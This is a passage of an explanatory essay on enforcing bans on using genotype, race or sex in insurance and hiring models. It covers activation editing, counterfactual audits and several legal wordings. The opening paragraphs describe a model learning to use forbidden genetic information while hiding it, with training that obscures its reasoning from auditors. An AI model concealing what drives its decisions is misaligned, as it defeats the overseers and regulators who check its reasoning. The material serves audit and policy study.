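Shortcuts differ from banned attributes in that they often leave signs in the finished work, whereas a premium of 9,615 does not reveal whether genetic information affected it. The model in Google's run was also learning from rewards and penalties, so the result does not show what happens when an insurer only gives an instruction. It is closer to a case where an insurer rewards a model for predicting claims accurately and penalises it for mentioning genes. The model could then do best by using the genetic information without mentioning it.

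Penalising only the final answer may not avoid the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found in simple experiments that a model trained with a penalty for mentioning something in its answer also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task.

A ban on mentions is still useful in letters to customers. It can stop an insurer from telling a woman about a genetic risk she did not want to know about, although the price may still reveal it, and so may the wording, as in Huang and colleagues' tests. The insurer could remove references to genes after the model writes the letters, rather than train the model to avoid them, so that an auditor could still read the original reasoning.

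### Telling a model not to think about something

A language model's internal representations consist of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for patterns in them that correspond to a concept. Here, a model is "thinking about" X if its activations contain the pattern for X, which does not imply that it has conscious thoughts.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested whether an instruction can suppress such a pattern. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then compared how closely the activations matched the pattern for that word and the patterns for other unrelated words.

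The match was weaker when the models were told not to think about the word, but still above the baseline. This basic result held for every model tested. Offering a reward for thinking about the word, or for not thinking about it, had much the same effect as a direct instruction. The models could therefore adjust their internal activity on request but could not completely remove the word from it.

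The instruction names the word, which may be part of why the word remains. An insurer that writes "do not think about BRCA" faces the same difficulty. Genetic risk might be harder to suppress because it helps predict claims, whereas aquariums were irrelevant to the sentence. The study does not show how much harder it would be.

In some models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the internal pattern for a word they were told to think about had faded to baseline by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what they wrote. Finding a pattern for a piece of information is therefore weak evidence that the information changed an answer. A ban on such patterns could also forbid ordinary reading, since a model that checks medical claims has to represent "BRCA" to understand a doctor's letter that mentions it.

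An insurer usually cannot inspect a commercial model's activations, so it would depend on the developer to check compliance with this rule. Reading the model's written reasoning may also become a less complete substitute for inspecting activations. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model can do some of its reasoning outside the usual written steps.

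### Editing race and sex inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can change them directly. Karvonen and Marks did this with four models whose weights anyone can download. They first gave each model short invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u, that roughly tracks race or sex. They then adjusted every activation v:

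v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black applicants averaged 6 on this scale and White applicants 2, the edit would set every applicant's value to 4. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and for every piece of text, while the model was reading the résumé and deciding.

The edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 point and always to under 2.5, including in the settings where written warnings had failed. Three of the models lost about 1 point or less on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the fourth, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7. Setting everyone to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

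The edit also worked when the résumé contained no name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mainly White one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's details in the prompt, models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. An edit based on race in unrelated scenarios greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that much of the college's effect came from what it revealed about race rather than from its prestige or location.

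This resembles the regression test for proxies described earlier, but it is less certain because the direction might also encode things correlated with race in the model's training data, such as income or neighbourhood.

Like the linear concept erasure described earlier, the edit changes one direction and may leave other traces of race. Karvonen and Marks measured the models' decisions, so their results show that race affected those decisions less, but not that the models no longer represented it. The effect on decisions matters more for a ban on using race.

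An insurer would need a direction for genotype. A developer could build one from sentences that state whether someone carries a variant, but that direction might not cover weaker clues, such as extra screening or an aunt's operation. The study tested only Black and White applicants and only men and women, so it provides little evidence about whether a genotype direction would cover such clues.

### Counting the answers that change

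Suppose a tester makes 1,000 pairs of files. In 60 pairs the model accepts only the first version, in 25 it accepts only the second, and in the other 915 it gives both the same answer. The acceptance rates differ by (60 − 25) / 1,000, or 3.5 percentage points.

Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test to decide whether such a gap could be due to chance. The test uses only the 85 pairs with different answers. If X made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 60 to 25 would happen only about twice in 10,000 tests. A tester who tries many attributes needs a stricter standard, because some will show a gap by chance.

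An even split does not prove that X had no effect. If 40 pairs changed in each direction, the gap would be zero, but X might still have decided 80 people's applications, or the model might have given different answers at random. To tell these apart, the tester can submit identical files and see how often the answers differ. Comparing premiums also helps, since a small effect can change the premium without changing a yes-or-no decision.

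A rule that can be checked this way must specify which changes to a file should not affect the answer, which answers it covers, and how large a gap it allows. The hiring results suggest that it should also require testing with the company's full prompt, and retesting whenever that prompt changes.

### When the attribute runs through a whole life

A name is easy to swap because little else in a résumé depends on it. A gene variant is harder to swap because it can affect decades of a person's medical records. If a woman carries a BRCA variant, her file may mention her mother's cancer, extra scans, an operation to prevent cancer, and a year away from work to care for a sister. A tester would have to decide which of these to change along with the genetic test result.

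A model that has reconstructed the gene can pass a test that changes too little. The insurer's model described earlier sees only a flag that is more common among carriers. Changing an applicant's genotype without changing her flag leaves her price the same, so the model passes. Yet if everyone buys, carriers pay about 8,770 on average and non-carriers about 6,250.

Changing too much causes the opposite error. If the tester removes the mother's illness and everything that followed from it, the woman may have a different job, income and history of depression. Some of these could affect her risk for reasons unrelated to her genes, so a lower price for the edited file would not prove that the model used the variant. The tester also has to decide whether to change the woman's high blood pressure if the variant caused it, which is the same choice about causal routes that the discrimination-free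 price requires.

Even with a clear rule, there may be many versions of the same person's life without the variant. In the earlier example of 25 weak clues, turning a typical carrier's file into a typical non-carrier's could mean removing five of her 15 clues, and there are 3,003 ways to choose them. A formula that only counts clues would make the same prediction from each resulting file, but a language model might make different ones.

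Edited files can also become implausible. In Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test, an edit gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation, an unlikely combination that could affect the model's answer. Their quality check rejected 42% of the attributes they had planned to test, mostly short changes to structured files, because the edits might also have changed something else. An editor has many more chances to make such mistakes in a file containing 30 years of letters.

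A tester can avoid rewriting the whole file by adding one clue that reveals X and little else, as Karvonen and Marks did with the alumni groups. To test a genetic ban, the tester could compare the price when the file mentions membership of a BRCA patients' group with the price when it mentions a similar group for a condition that does not affect claims. A difference would be good evidence that the model reacts to that clue. To learn how the model responds to clues already in real files, an auditor would do better to compare the prices of real carriers and non-carriers with a benchmark such as the discrimination-free price. That comparison requires someone to hold their genotypes.

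## How laws word the prohibition

Suppose the flag in the earlier examples marks frequent cancer screening, which predicts claims only because gene carriers are screened more often. A life insurer's model sets a price of 9,615 for flagged applicants and 5,405 for everyone else, although the insurer has never seen a genetic test result. Whether this breaks a ban depends on its wording, and existing laws use at least six. Some of these laws cover other markets or traits, so the table shows how each wording would apply to the flag if the law covered genes in life insurance.

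| What the law restricts | Example | Could the insurer use the flag? | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source of information | Australia's 2026 Act | Probably | The regulator: that the insurer asked for or used information about genetic testing |
| A category of information | GINA | Probably | The accuser: that the company asked for genetic information or acted on it |
| An inference | European data protection law | Only under an exception, such as explicit consent | The company: that it may lawfully process the data |
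| Awareness | American insider-trading rule 10b5-1 | Yes, unless an inference counts as awareness | The regulator: that the decision-maker knew the fact |
| An effect | Colorado's insurance law | Not if it causes an unjustified gap between groups | The insurer: that its own tests show no such gap |
| Everything not on a list | Affordable Care Act | No | The insurer: that its prices follow from the listed factors |

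### Banning a source

Australia bans life insurers from using information that comes from genetic testing when they decide whether to offer cover and on what terms. The ban is part of the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Genetic Testing Protections in Life Insurance and Other Measures)* (2026), which the Federal Register of Legislation lists as in force. It applies to decisions made from 8 October 2026, and affects older policies only when the insurer and customer change them.

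The Act protects information about whether an applicant or a blood relative has had genetic testing, intends to, or has been advised to. It also protects all information about the tests, including the results. An insurer breaks the law if it solicits or uses such information to assess an applicant's risk and then relies on that assessment in its decision.

The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), does not have to prove that the insurer meant to break the law or that the information changed the outcome. An insurer that weighs an applicant's BRCA result and then charges her the ordinary price has still committed an offence, unless the Act's exception for consent applies. ASIC therefore doesn't need to work out what she would have paid otherwise, which is very difficult when a gene affects decades of medical records. It can check the insurer's files for test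 results and read its application forms and letters to doctors. Cueto puts the maximum penalty at A$1.65 million.

Insurers may still use the name of any disease that a doctor has diagnosed in the applicant or a blood relative, even if the diagnosis relied on a genetic test. For the applicant's own disease, they may also use information about its likely course and treatment. What counts as a diagnosis is therefore very important. In *Ban on the use of adverse genetic testing results in life insurance*, a submission on behalf of more than 60 organisations, Tiller (2025) warned that doctors sometimes call a mere predisposition a syndrome, which insurers might then treat as a disease.

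The Act deals with most of this problem. A predisposition does not count as a disease until a doctor has diagnosed the disease, and the diagnosis must rest on the person's history, a medical examination and relevant test results. Draft regulations also list 14 predispositions to remove doubt, according to the Assistant Treasurer's *Exposure Draft Explanatory Statement* (2026). One is Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of bowel cancer. A positive test for it is protected, but a diagnosis of colon cancer in the same person is not.

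### Estimates from other records

The Australian ban probably does not cover the screening flag, because a record of cancer screening is not information about genetic testing. Tiller proposed a clause to cover genetic information that insurers infer from other data, such as how often someone has screening or which medicines they are eligible for. For example, people with Lynch syndrome may have a colonoscopy every year from the age of 30. Tiller cited reports that Canadian insurers had avoided their country's ban by making such inferences, but gave no figures on how common this was.

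The Australian Human Rights Commission made a similar recommendation in its *Comments* (2025). In January 2026, it listed that recommendation among those the government had not accepted, in its *Submission to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee* (2026). Parliament then passed the Act without it.

If an underwriter writes "yearly colonoscopies since 30, probably Lynch", a court might decide that the note is information about a genetic test result, particularly if the applicant has taken the test. A pricing model that gives yearly colonoscopies a positive weight produces no such note. Tiller's clause would settle the underwriter's case, but ASIC would still have to show that the model's weight on colonoscopies was an inference about genes.

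The Act is much stricter about biological measurements. Its definition of genetic testing includes epigenetic tests, and the analysis of proteins, other biomarkers or metabolites either to infer a genotype or to predict a person's risk of future disease. In the Council of Australian Life Insurers' *Exposure draft and explanatory statement* (2026), the industry repeated its request to delete the part about biomarkers, which Parliament had kept. The industry's concern was that this part could cover ordinary tests of cholesterol and blood sugar.

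Read literally, the definition oddly treats predicting heart disease from cholesterol as genetic testing, but not inferring BRCA status from screening and shopping records. It depends on where the data came from, however accurately they reveal the gene.

Insurers could argue that the ban does not cover a calculation they run on an old cholesterol test, because the Act protects information about tests that a person has "undergone" and nobody undergoes a calculation. The Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026) also states that the ban does not limit insurers' existing ability to use signs and symptoms of disease. Regulations can override the Act's definitions, so the government could exempt cholesterol tests, or add inferred genetic information, without passing another Act. The Human Rights Commission opposed this power because the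 government could also use it to weaken the ban.

Australia's Disability Discrimination Act might offer some protection against inferences. According to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Genetic discrimination in life insurance underwriting*, it covers disabilities that people may develop because of their genes and those that others believe they have. But life insurers may treat such people less favourably if this is reasonable based on data or other relevant information. The 2026 Act removes that defence only for discrimination based on protected genetic information. An insurer that priced on the flag could still use the defence, and its claims statistics would support that defence.

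The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues* records that a member of the public suggested different wording to the Senate committee that examined the bill. The proposal would ban indirect use of genetic information through risk scores and other proxies "substantially informed by genetic data". This would cover a score that another company had calculated from DNA, but not the insurer's model, which learned only from claims and permitted data. A ban on reconstruction has to cover models that have never had access to genetic data.

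### What the Australian ban costs honest insurers

Under the Australian ban, soliciting protected genetic information includes requesting a kind of information that contains it. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the government's explanatory memorandum gives requests for full medical records as an example. An insurer that asks for an applicant's whole medical file so that a language model can read it therefore risks committing an offence before the model has inferred anything.

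Doctors may send insurers test results that nobody requested. The Council of Australian Life Insurers argues that an insurer could then avoid the offence only by not deciding on the application. It wants "use" to mean that the insurer "actually considered and applied" the information, so that the insurer could pass the application to an employee who had not seen the result. Regulation Tomorrow reports that, according to the explanatory memorandum, the ban is not meant to cover merely handling or disposing of results that arrive by accident. The Act contains no such exception. Financial advisers told the Senate committee that doctors might have to check files more carefully before sending them, which could cause delays and raise costs.

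The insurers' narrower definition would protect honest companies, but it would also make ASIC's job harder. Proving that an underwriter opened a file is much easier than proving that she considered and applied what she read. The Council also requested a safe harbour for insurers that tell doctors to leave out genetic results, which would cause ASIC less trouble because it could check the insurers' letters to doctors.

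The Act allows insurers to use a favourable result if the applicant offers it without prompting, consents in writing and is no worse off because of it. If ASIC brings a case, the insurer has to produce some evidence that these conditions were met. This permission resembles the exception for negative results described earlier, which helped flagged non-carriers but revealed who the flagged carriers were.

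Tiller feared that insurers would offer discounts for good results, which would in effect penalise everyone else. In 2000, Australia's competition regulator approved an industry policy that ruled out such discounts, but by December 2016 the industry's standard no longer included that promise. Under the 2026 Act, an insurer that advertises a discount for sharing good results would probably be soliciting them, because the Act's definition of soliciting includes incentives. An applicant who hears about the discount from a friend could still volunteer her result.

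The Actuaries Institute's *Ban on genetic tests in life insurance* (2025) objected to letting applicants disclose only their good results. It argued that anyone who disclosed one genetic result should have to disclose them all. That rule would stop a man from sharing a good result for heart disease while hiding a bad one for cancer. But people with only bad results would still disclose nothing, so insurers could draw conclusions from their silence.

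An insurer faces no penalty for soliciting unless it then makes a decision about a policy. Tiller describes insurers telling a broker that they will consider a client once she has taken a test. If she never applies, the insurer has not decided whether to offer cover, so the offence does not apply.

For now, a ban takes away little information that insurers were using. Tiller quotes industry figures showing that genetic results led to worse terms in 90 cases in 2022, less than 0.05% of underwriting decisions. Without a ban, that number could have grown as more people took tests. It also leaves out people who avoided applying for insurance or being tested.

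### Other bans on sources

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2020, makes it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test, or disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract. It also forbids companies to collect, use or disclose the results without the person's written consent. These prohibitions apply even before an insurer makes a decision, so the Canadian law covers the broker's client whom the Australian law misses.

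Canada defines a genetic test more narrowly, as one that analyses DNA, RNA or chromosomes for purposes such as predicting disease. Epigenetic tests do not read the DNA sequence, so lawyers could argue about whether they qualify. Tests that estimate biological age from proteins appear to fall outside the definition, whereas the Australian Act covers them if the aim is to predict disease. An estimate from screening records also falls outside the Canadian definition, and insurers may ask about family history.

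Florida's 2020 law addresses the cholesterol problem directly. It excludes routine blood and urine tests from its prohibition unless someone conducts them to obtain genetic information, and it also excludes questions about family history. This gives honest insurers more certainty than the Australian wording does. But a rule based on purpose suits people better than models, because an insurer that trains a model to predict claims from routine blood tests may not intend to learn about genes, even if the model recovers most of their effect.

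American states are still adding laws of this kind. Maryland passed one in 2025, and a model law is before state insurance legislators.

### Banning a category

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) defines genetic information partly by what it is about. It includes the genetic tests of a person and her relatives, and also any disease that has appeared in relatives as distant as great-great-grandparents. A health insurer therefore can't charge a woman more because her mother had breast cancer, even if nobody in the family has taken a genetic test. GINA does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance.

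A ban that includes family history stops insurers from using one of the best proxies for a gene, and it avoids disputes about whether an insurer used a mother's illness to guess her daughter's genotype. But it also requires insurers to ignore what family history indicates about shared diet, smoking and poverty.

GINA is also more precise than the Australian Act about blood tests. A test of proteins or metabolites counts as genetic only if it detects genotypes, mutations or changes in chromosomes. Under federal regulations, for example, a cholesterol test does not count. This leaves open how accurate a guess must be before a test "detects" a genotype. If a model identified carriers from their blood proteins with an AUC of 0.64, an insurer could reasonably argue that it had not detected their genotypes.

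The screening flag is probably outside GINA's definition as well, because GINA protects information about genetic tests, counselling and education, and ordinary cancer screening is none of these. Prince and Schwarcz's Facebook example is also hard to fit within the definition, because membership of a group that campaigns for BRCA testing does not show that a member has taken a test or has a sick relative.

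GINA's employment rules make it hard to challenge a proxy by its results, because they expressly rule out "disparate impact" claims, which challenge a practice for falling more heavily on one group, regardless of why the employer adopted it. An employee who believes that a hiring model has inferred her genotype must therefore show that the employer acted because of her genetic information, usually without access to the model.

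It is much easier to prove that an employer asked for the information. In 2015, a jury in Atlanta awarded about $2.2 million to two warehouse workers whose employer had requested cheek swabs to find out who was leaving faeces in the building. The tests cleared both men. They won even though the employer had not used the results against them and the DNA comparison had nothing to do with disease.

Federal rules also give honest employers the kind of safe harbour that Australian insurers want. When an employer asks a doctor for medical information, it can include a standard warning not to send genetic information. If the doctor sends some anyway, the law generally treats the employer as having received it by accident. The warning is easy to add, and a regulator can check whether the employer used it.

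### Banning an inference

European data protection law comes closer to regulating inferences themselves. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids companies and public bodies from processing certain sensitive data, including genetic and health data, unless an exception applies. The European Court of Justice considered indirect evidence of such traits in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of some publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner.

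In 2022, the court ruled that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The ruling extends protection to ordinary data, such as names, that reveal something sensitive. In a 2024 case about medicines sold online, the court went further and accepted a probable inference, treating customers' orders as health data even though the medicines might have been for somebody else.

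The court did not set a minimum probability, which matters when data contain many weak clues. Each of the 25 weak clues described earlier raises the chance that someone is a carrier only from 10% to about 14%, but together they identify carriers far better than the flag does. A rule that counted every weak clue as genetic data might cover almost everything in an insurer's files, while a rule limited to strong clues would let the insurer identify carriers by combining weak ones.

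A European regulator can examine a company's data, instructions and stated purposes without proving that anyone paid a higher price. The company must be able to show that it complied, which puts the burden on the party that has the records. But honest companies may have to seek permission to use data they never intended to treat as sensitive, and may find it harder to hold the data they need to check their models for discrimination.

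Article 9 also does not ban pricing by genotype, because people can explicitly consent to the use of their data. An applicant who needs insurance may have little choice but to consent. Member states can add stricter rules for genetic and health data, so whether an insurer can price by genotype depends partly on national law.

The European Union's AI Act bans inference more directly. Since February 2025, it has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to sort individuals by inferring their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits genotype and health, so a system that inferred a heart-disease gene from someone's face would not break this rule.

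A ban on inferring listed traits works best when a product outputs the inference itself. If a company sells software that labels faces by religion, a regulator can read the labels. A pricing model that uses a face to calculate a premium may never assign anyone to a category. The regulator would first have to establish that the calculation involved a forbidden inference, and adding genotype to the list would not remove that difficulty.

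### Banning awareness

American insider trading law has faced a similar problem with people. It forbids trading shares "on the basis of" important information the public does not have. A director who sells shares just before bad news can say she had already planned to sell them to pay for a house. In the 1990s, courts disagreed about whether the government had to prove that a trader had used the information or only that she had it.

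The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rule 10b5-1 in 2000 to settle when a trade is made "on the basis of" inside information. Under the rule, a trade meets that test if the trader was aware of the information when she traded. The regulator can prove awareness with emails, minutes of meetings and records of phone calls, and does not have to reconstruct her reasons. The rule burdens honest insiders who would have made the same trade without the information.

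The rule reduces that drawback by allowing defences, which the trader has to prove. She can trade under a written plan that she set up before she learned the information. The Commission tightened the rule in 2022 because some insiders seemed to adopt plans just before bad news. Directors and senior officers must now wait at least 90 days before the first trade under a new plan. A company also has a defence if it shows that the employee who made the decision did not know the information and that the company had reasonable procedures to keep such information from its traders.

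The Australian Act partly takes this approach, because it makes use an offence even if the use had no effect. Australian insurers have proposed passing a file to an employee who has not seen the test result, which is much like the company defence. An insurer could also copy the trading plan by lodging its pricing formula with a regulator before receiving any applications. If a doctor then sent a BRCA result by mistake, the insurer could show that the result could not have changed the price.

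Neither defence prevents reconstruction. An underwriter who has never seen the test result can still apply a formula that charges 4,210 more for the screening flag, and the insurer could have lodged that formula a year earlier. A legislature could define a model as "aware" of whatever someone could infer from its inputs, but then an insurer with rich data would count as aware, to some degree, of nearly every applicant's genotype. Inspecting the inside of the model would not resolve this either, because a model can represent a fact without using it. An awareness rule is therefore useful for test results that reach an insurer by accident, but much less useful for proxies.

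### Banning an effect

Colorado regulates the effects of insurers' data and models on groups of people. A 2021 law restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as shopping habits, and of models that rely on them. An insurer breaks the law if the data correlate with a protected characteristic and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, beyond what the underlying insurance risk reasonably justifies. The protected characteristics include race, sex, religion and disability, but the law does not name genotype.

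Nobody has to show that the model inferred race or that anyone intended it to. The state's governance rules require insurers to document and oversee their models and report to the regulator. These rules have applied to life insurers since 2023, and the state extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

A draft rule from 2023 set out a test in which life insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses. If a group's approval rate was at least five percentage points below that of White applicants, or its premiums were at least 5% higher, the insurer would have to investigate which data caused the difference. Errors in these estimates can hide such a difference, as earlier sections described.

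A 5% limit applied to genotype would easily detect use of the flag, because carriers pay about 40% more than non-carriers on average if everyone buys. But it would also detect a price that many people would consider fair. In the example where the flag marks a risky habit, carriers pay 17% more than non-carriers under the discrimination-free price, because they are more likely to have the habit. The second stage therefore has to separate the effect of the habit from the effect of the gene, which requires the causal judgements that an effect rule at first seems to avoid.

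It is hard to tell from names and addresses who carries a gene variant, and a genetic ban may forbid insurers to collect the genotypes an outcome test would need. Honest insurers would also have to pay for repeated testing and might stop using useful data because they could not explain a gap in outcomes. In return, a regulator would learn about the outcome that matters to people who want affordable insurance, including the effects of proxies nobody had thought to ban.

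### Listing what is permitted

The Affordable Care Act avoids most arguments about proxies in individual and small-group health insurance by letting prices vary only with age, family status, location and tobacco use. Insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most one and a half times as much as other people. The screening flag is not one of the four permitted factors, so an insurer may not price on it even if it has nothing to do with genes.

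A regulator can recalculate a customer's premium from her details on these four points and the insurer's published rates. If the result differs from what she was charged, the insurer has to explain why. The regulator does not need to know her genotype or understand a machine-learning model. The model may still infer the gene, but the insurer cannot lawfully use that inference to set her premium.

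This certainty costs insurers and low-risk customers money, because an insurer cannot charge more for a habit it discovers is dangerous or less for one it discovers is safe. Permitted factors can also carry some information about banned ones. Location, for example, is related to race, so the government has to control how insurers draw their pricing areas.

The list governs only prices, so insurers still have a reason to discourage unprofitable customers in other ways. The Act therefore includes a programme called risk adjustment, under which insurers with healthier customers pay insurers with sicker ones. In the example of the thousand applicants, a programme that paid insurers 3,115 for each flagged customer and collected 1,095 for each of the others would roughly balance. It would also cancel insurers' expected loss on flagged customers at a common price, removing the reason to avoid them.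 The prediction would then determine payments between insurers without changing what customers pay.

Most anti-discrimination laws let companies use any information that the law does not forbid. In their article on proxy discrimination, Prince and Schwarcz propose reversing this default in more settings, so that companies may use only the factors that the law approves. A list of banned proxies is bound to be incomplete, because a model that loses one proxy can rely on another. A list of approved factors avoids this problem because it excludes any new kind of data that companies collect, unless the law adds it to the list.

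They offer two other reforms for settings where a short list would reduce accuracy too much. One would require companies to collect and disclose data on which protected groups their customers or applicants belong to, so that outsiders could test the results for discrimination. The other would require companies to use models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted items, as the methods that average out a banned attribute do. Both reforms need records of the attribute, and under a genetic ban an outside body might have to hold them.

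A permitted list for life insurance would have to be longer than the Affordable Care Act's, because an insurer that could not ask about diagnosed cancer would attract people who were already dying. The list might include age, smoking, blood pressure and certain diagnoses. Each addition would improve predictions of death but might also make genotype easier to infer from the combined information, even if each item alone is only a weak clue.

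The regulator could measure this before approving the list. Using genotypes from a medical research database, it could test how well the proposed items together predict the variants the ban is meant to protect. It could then remove items that reveal a lot about genes but add little to predictions of death. It would have to repeat the test when it changed the list, but it would not need separate genotypes from each insurer.
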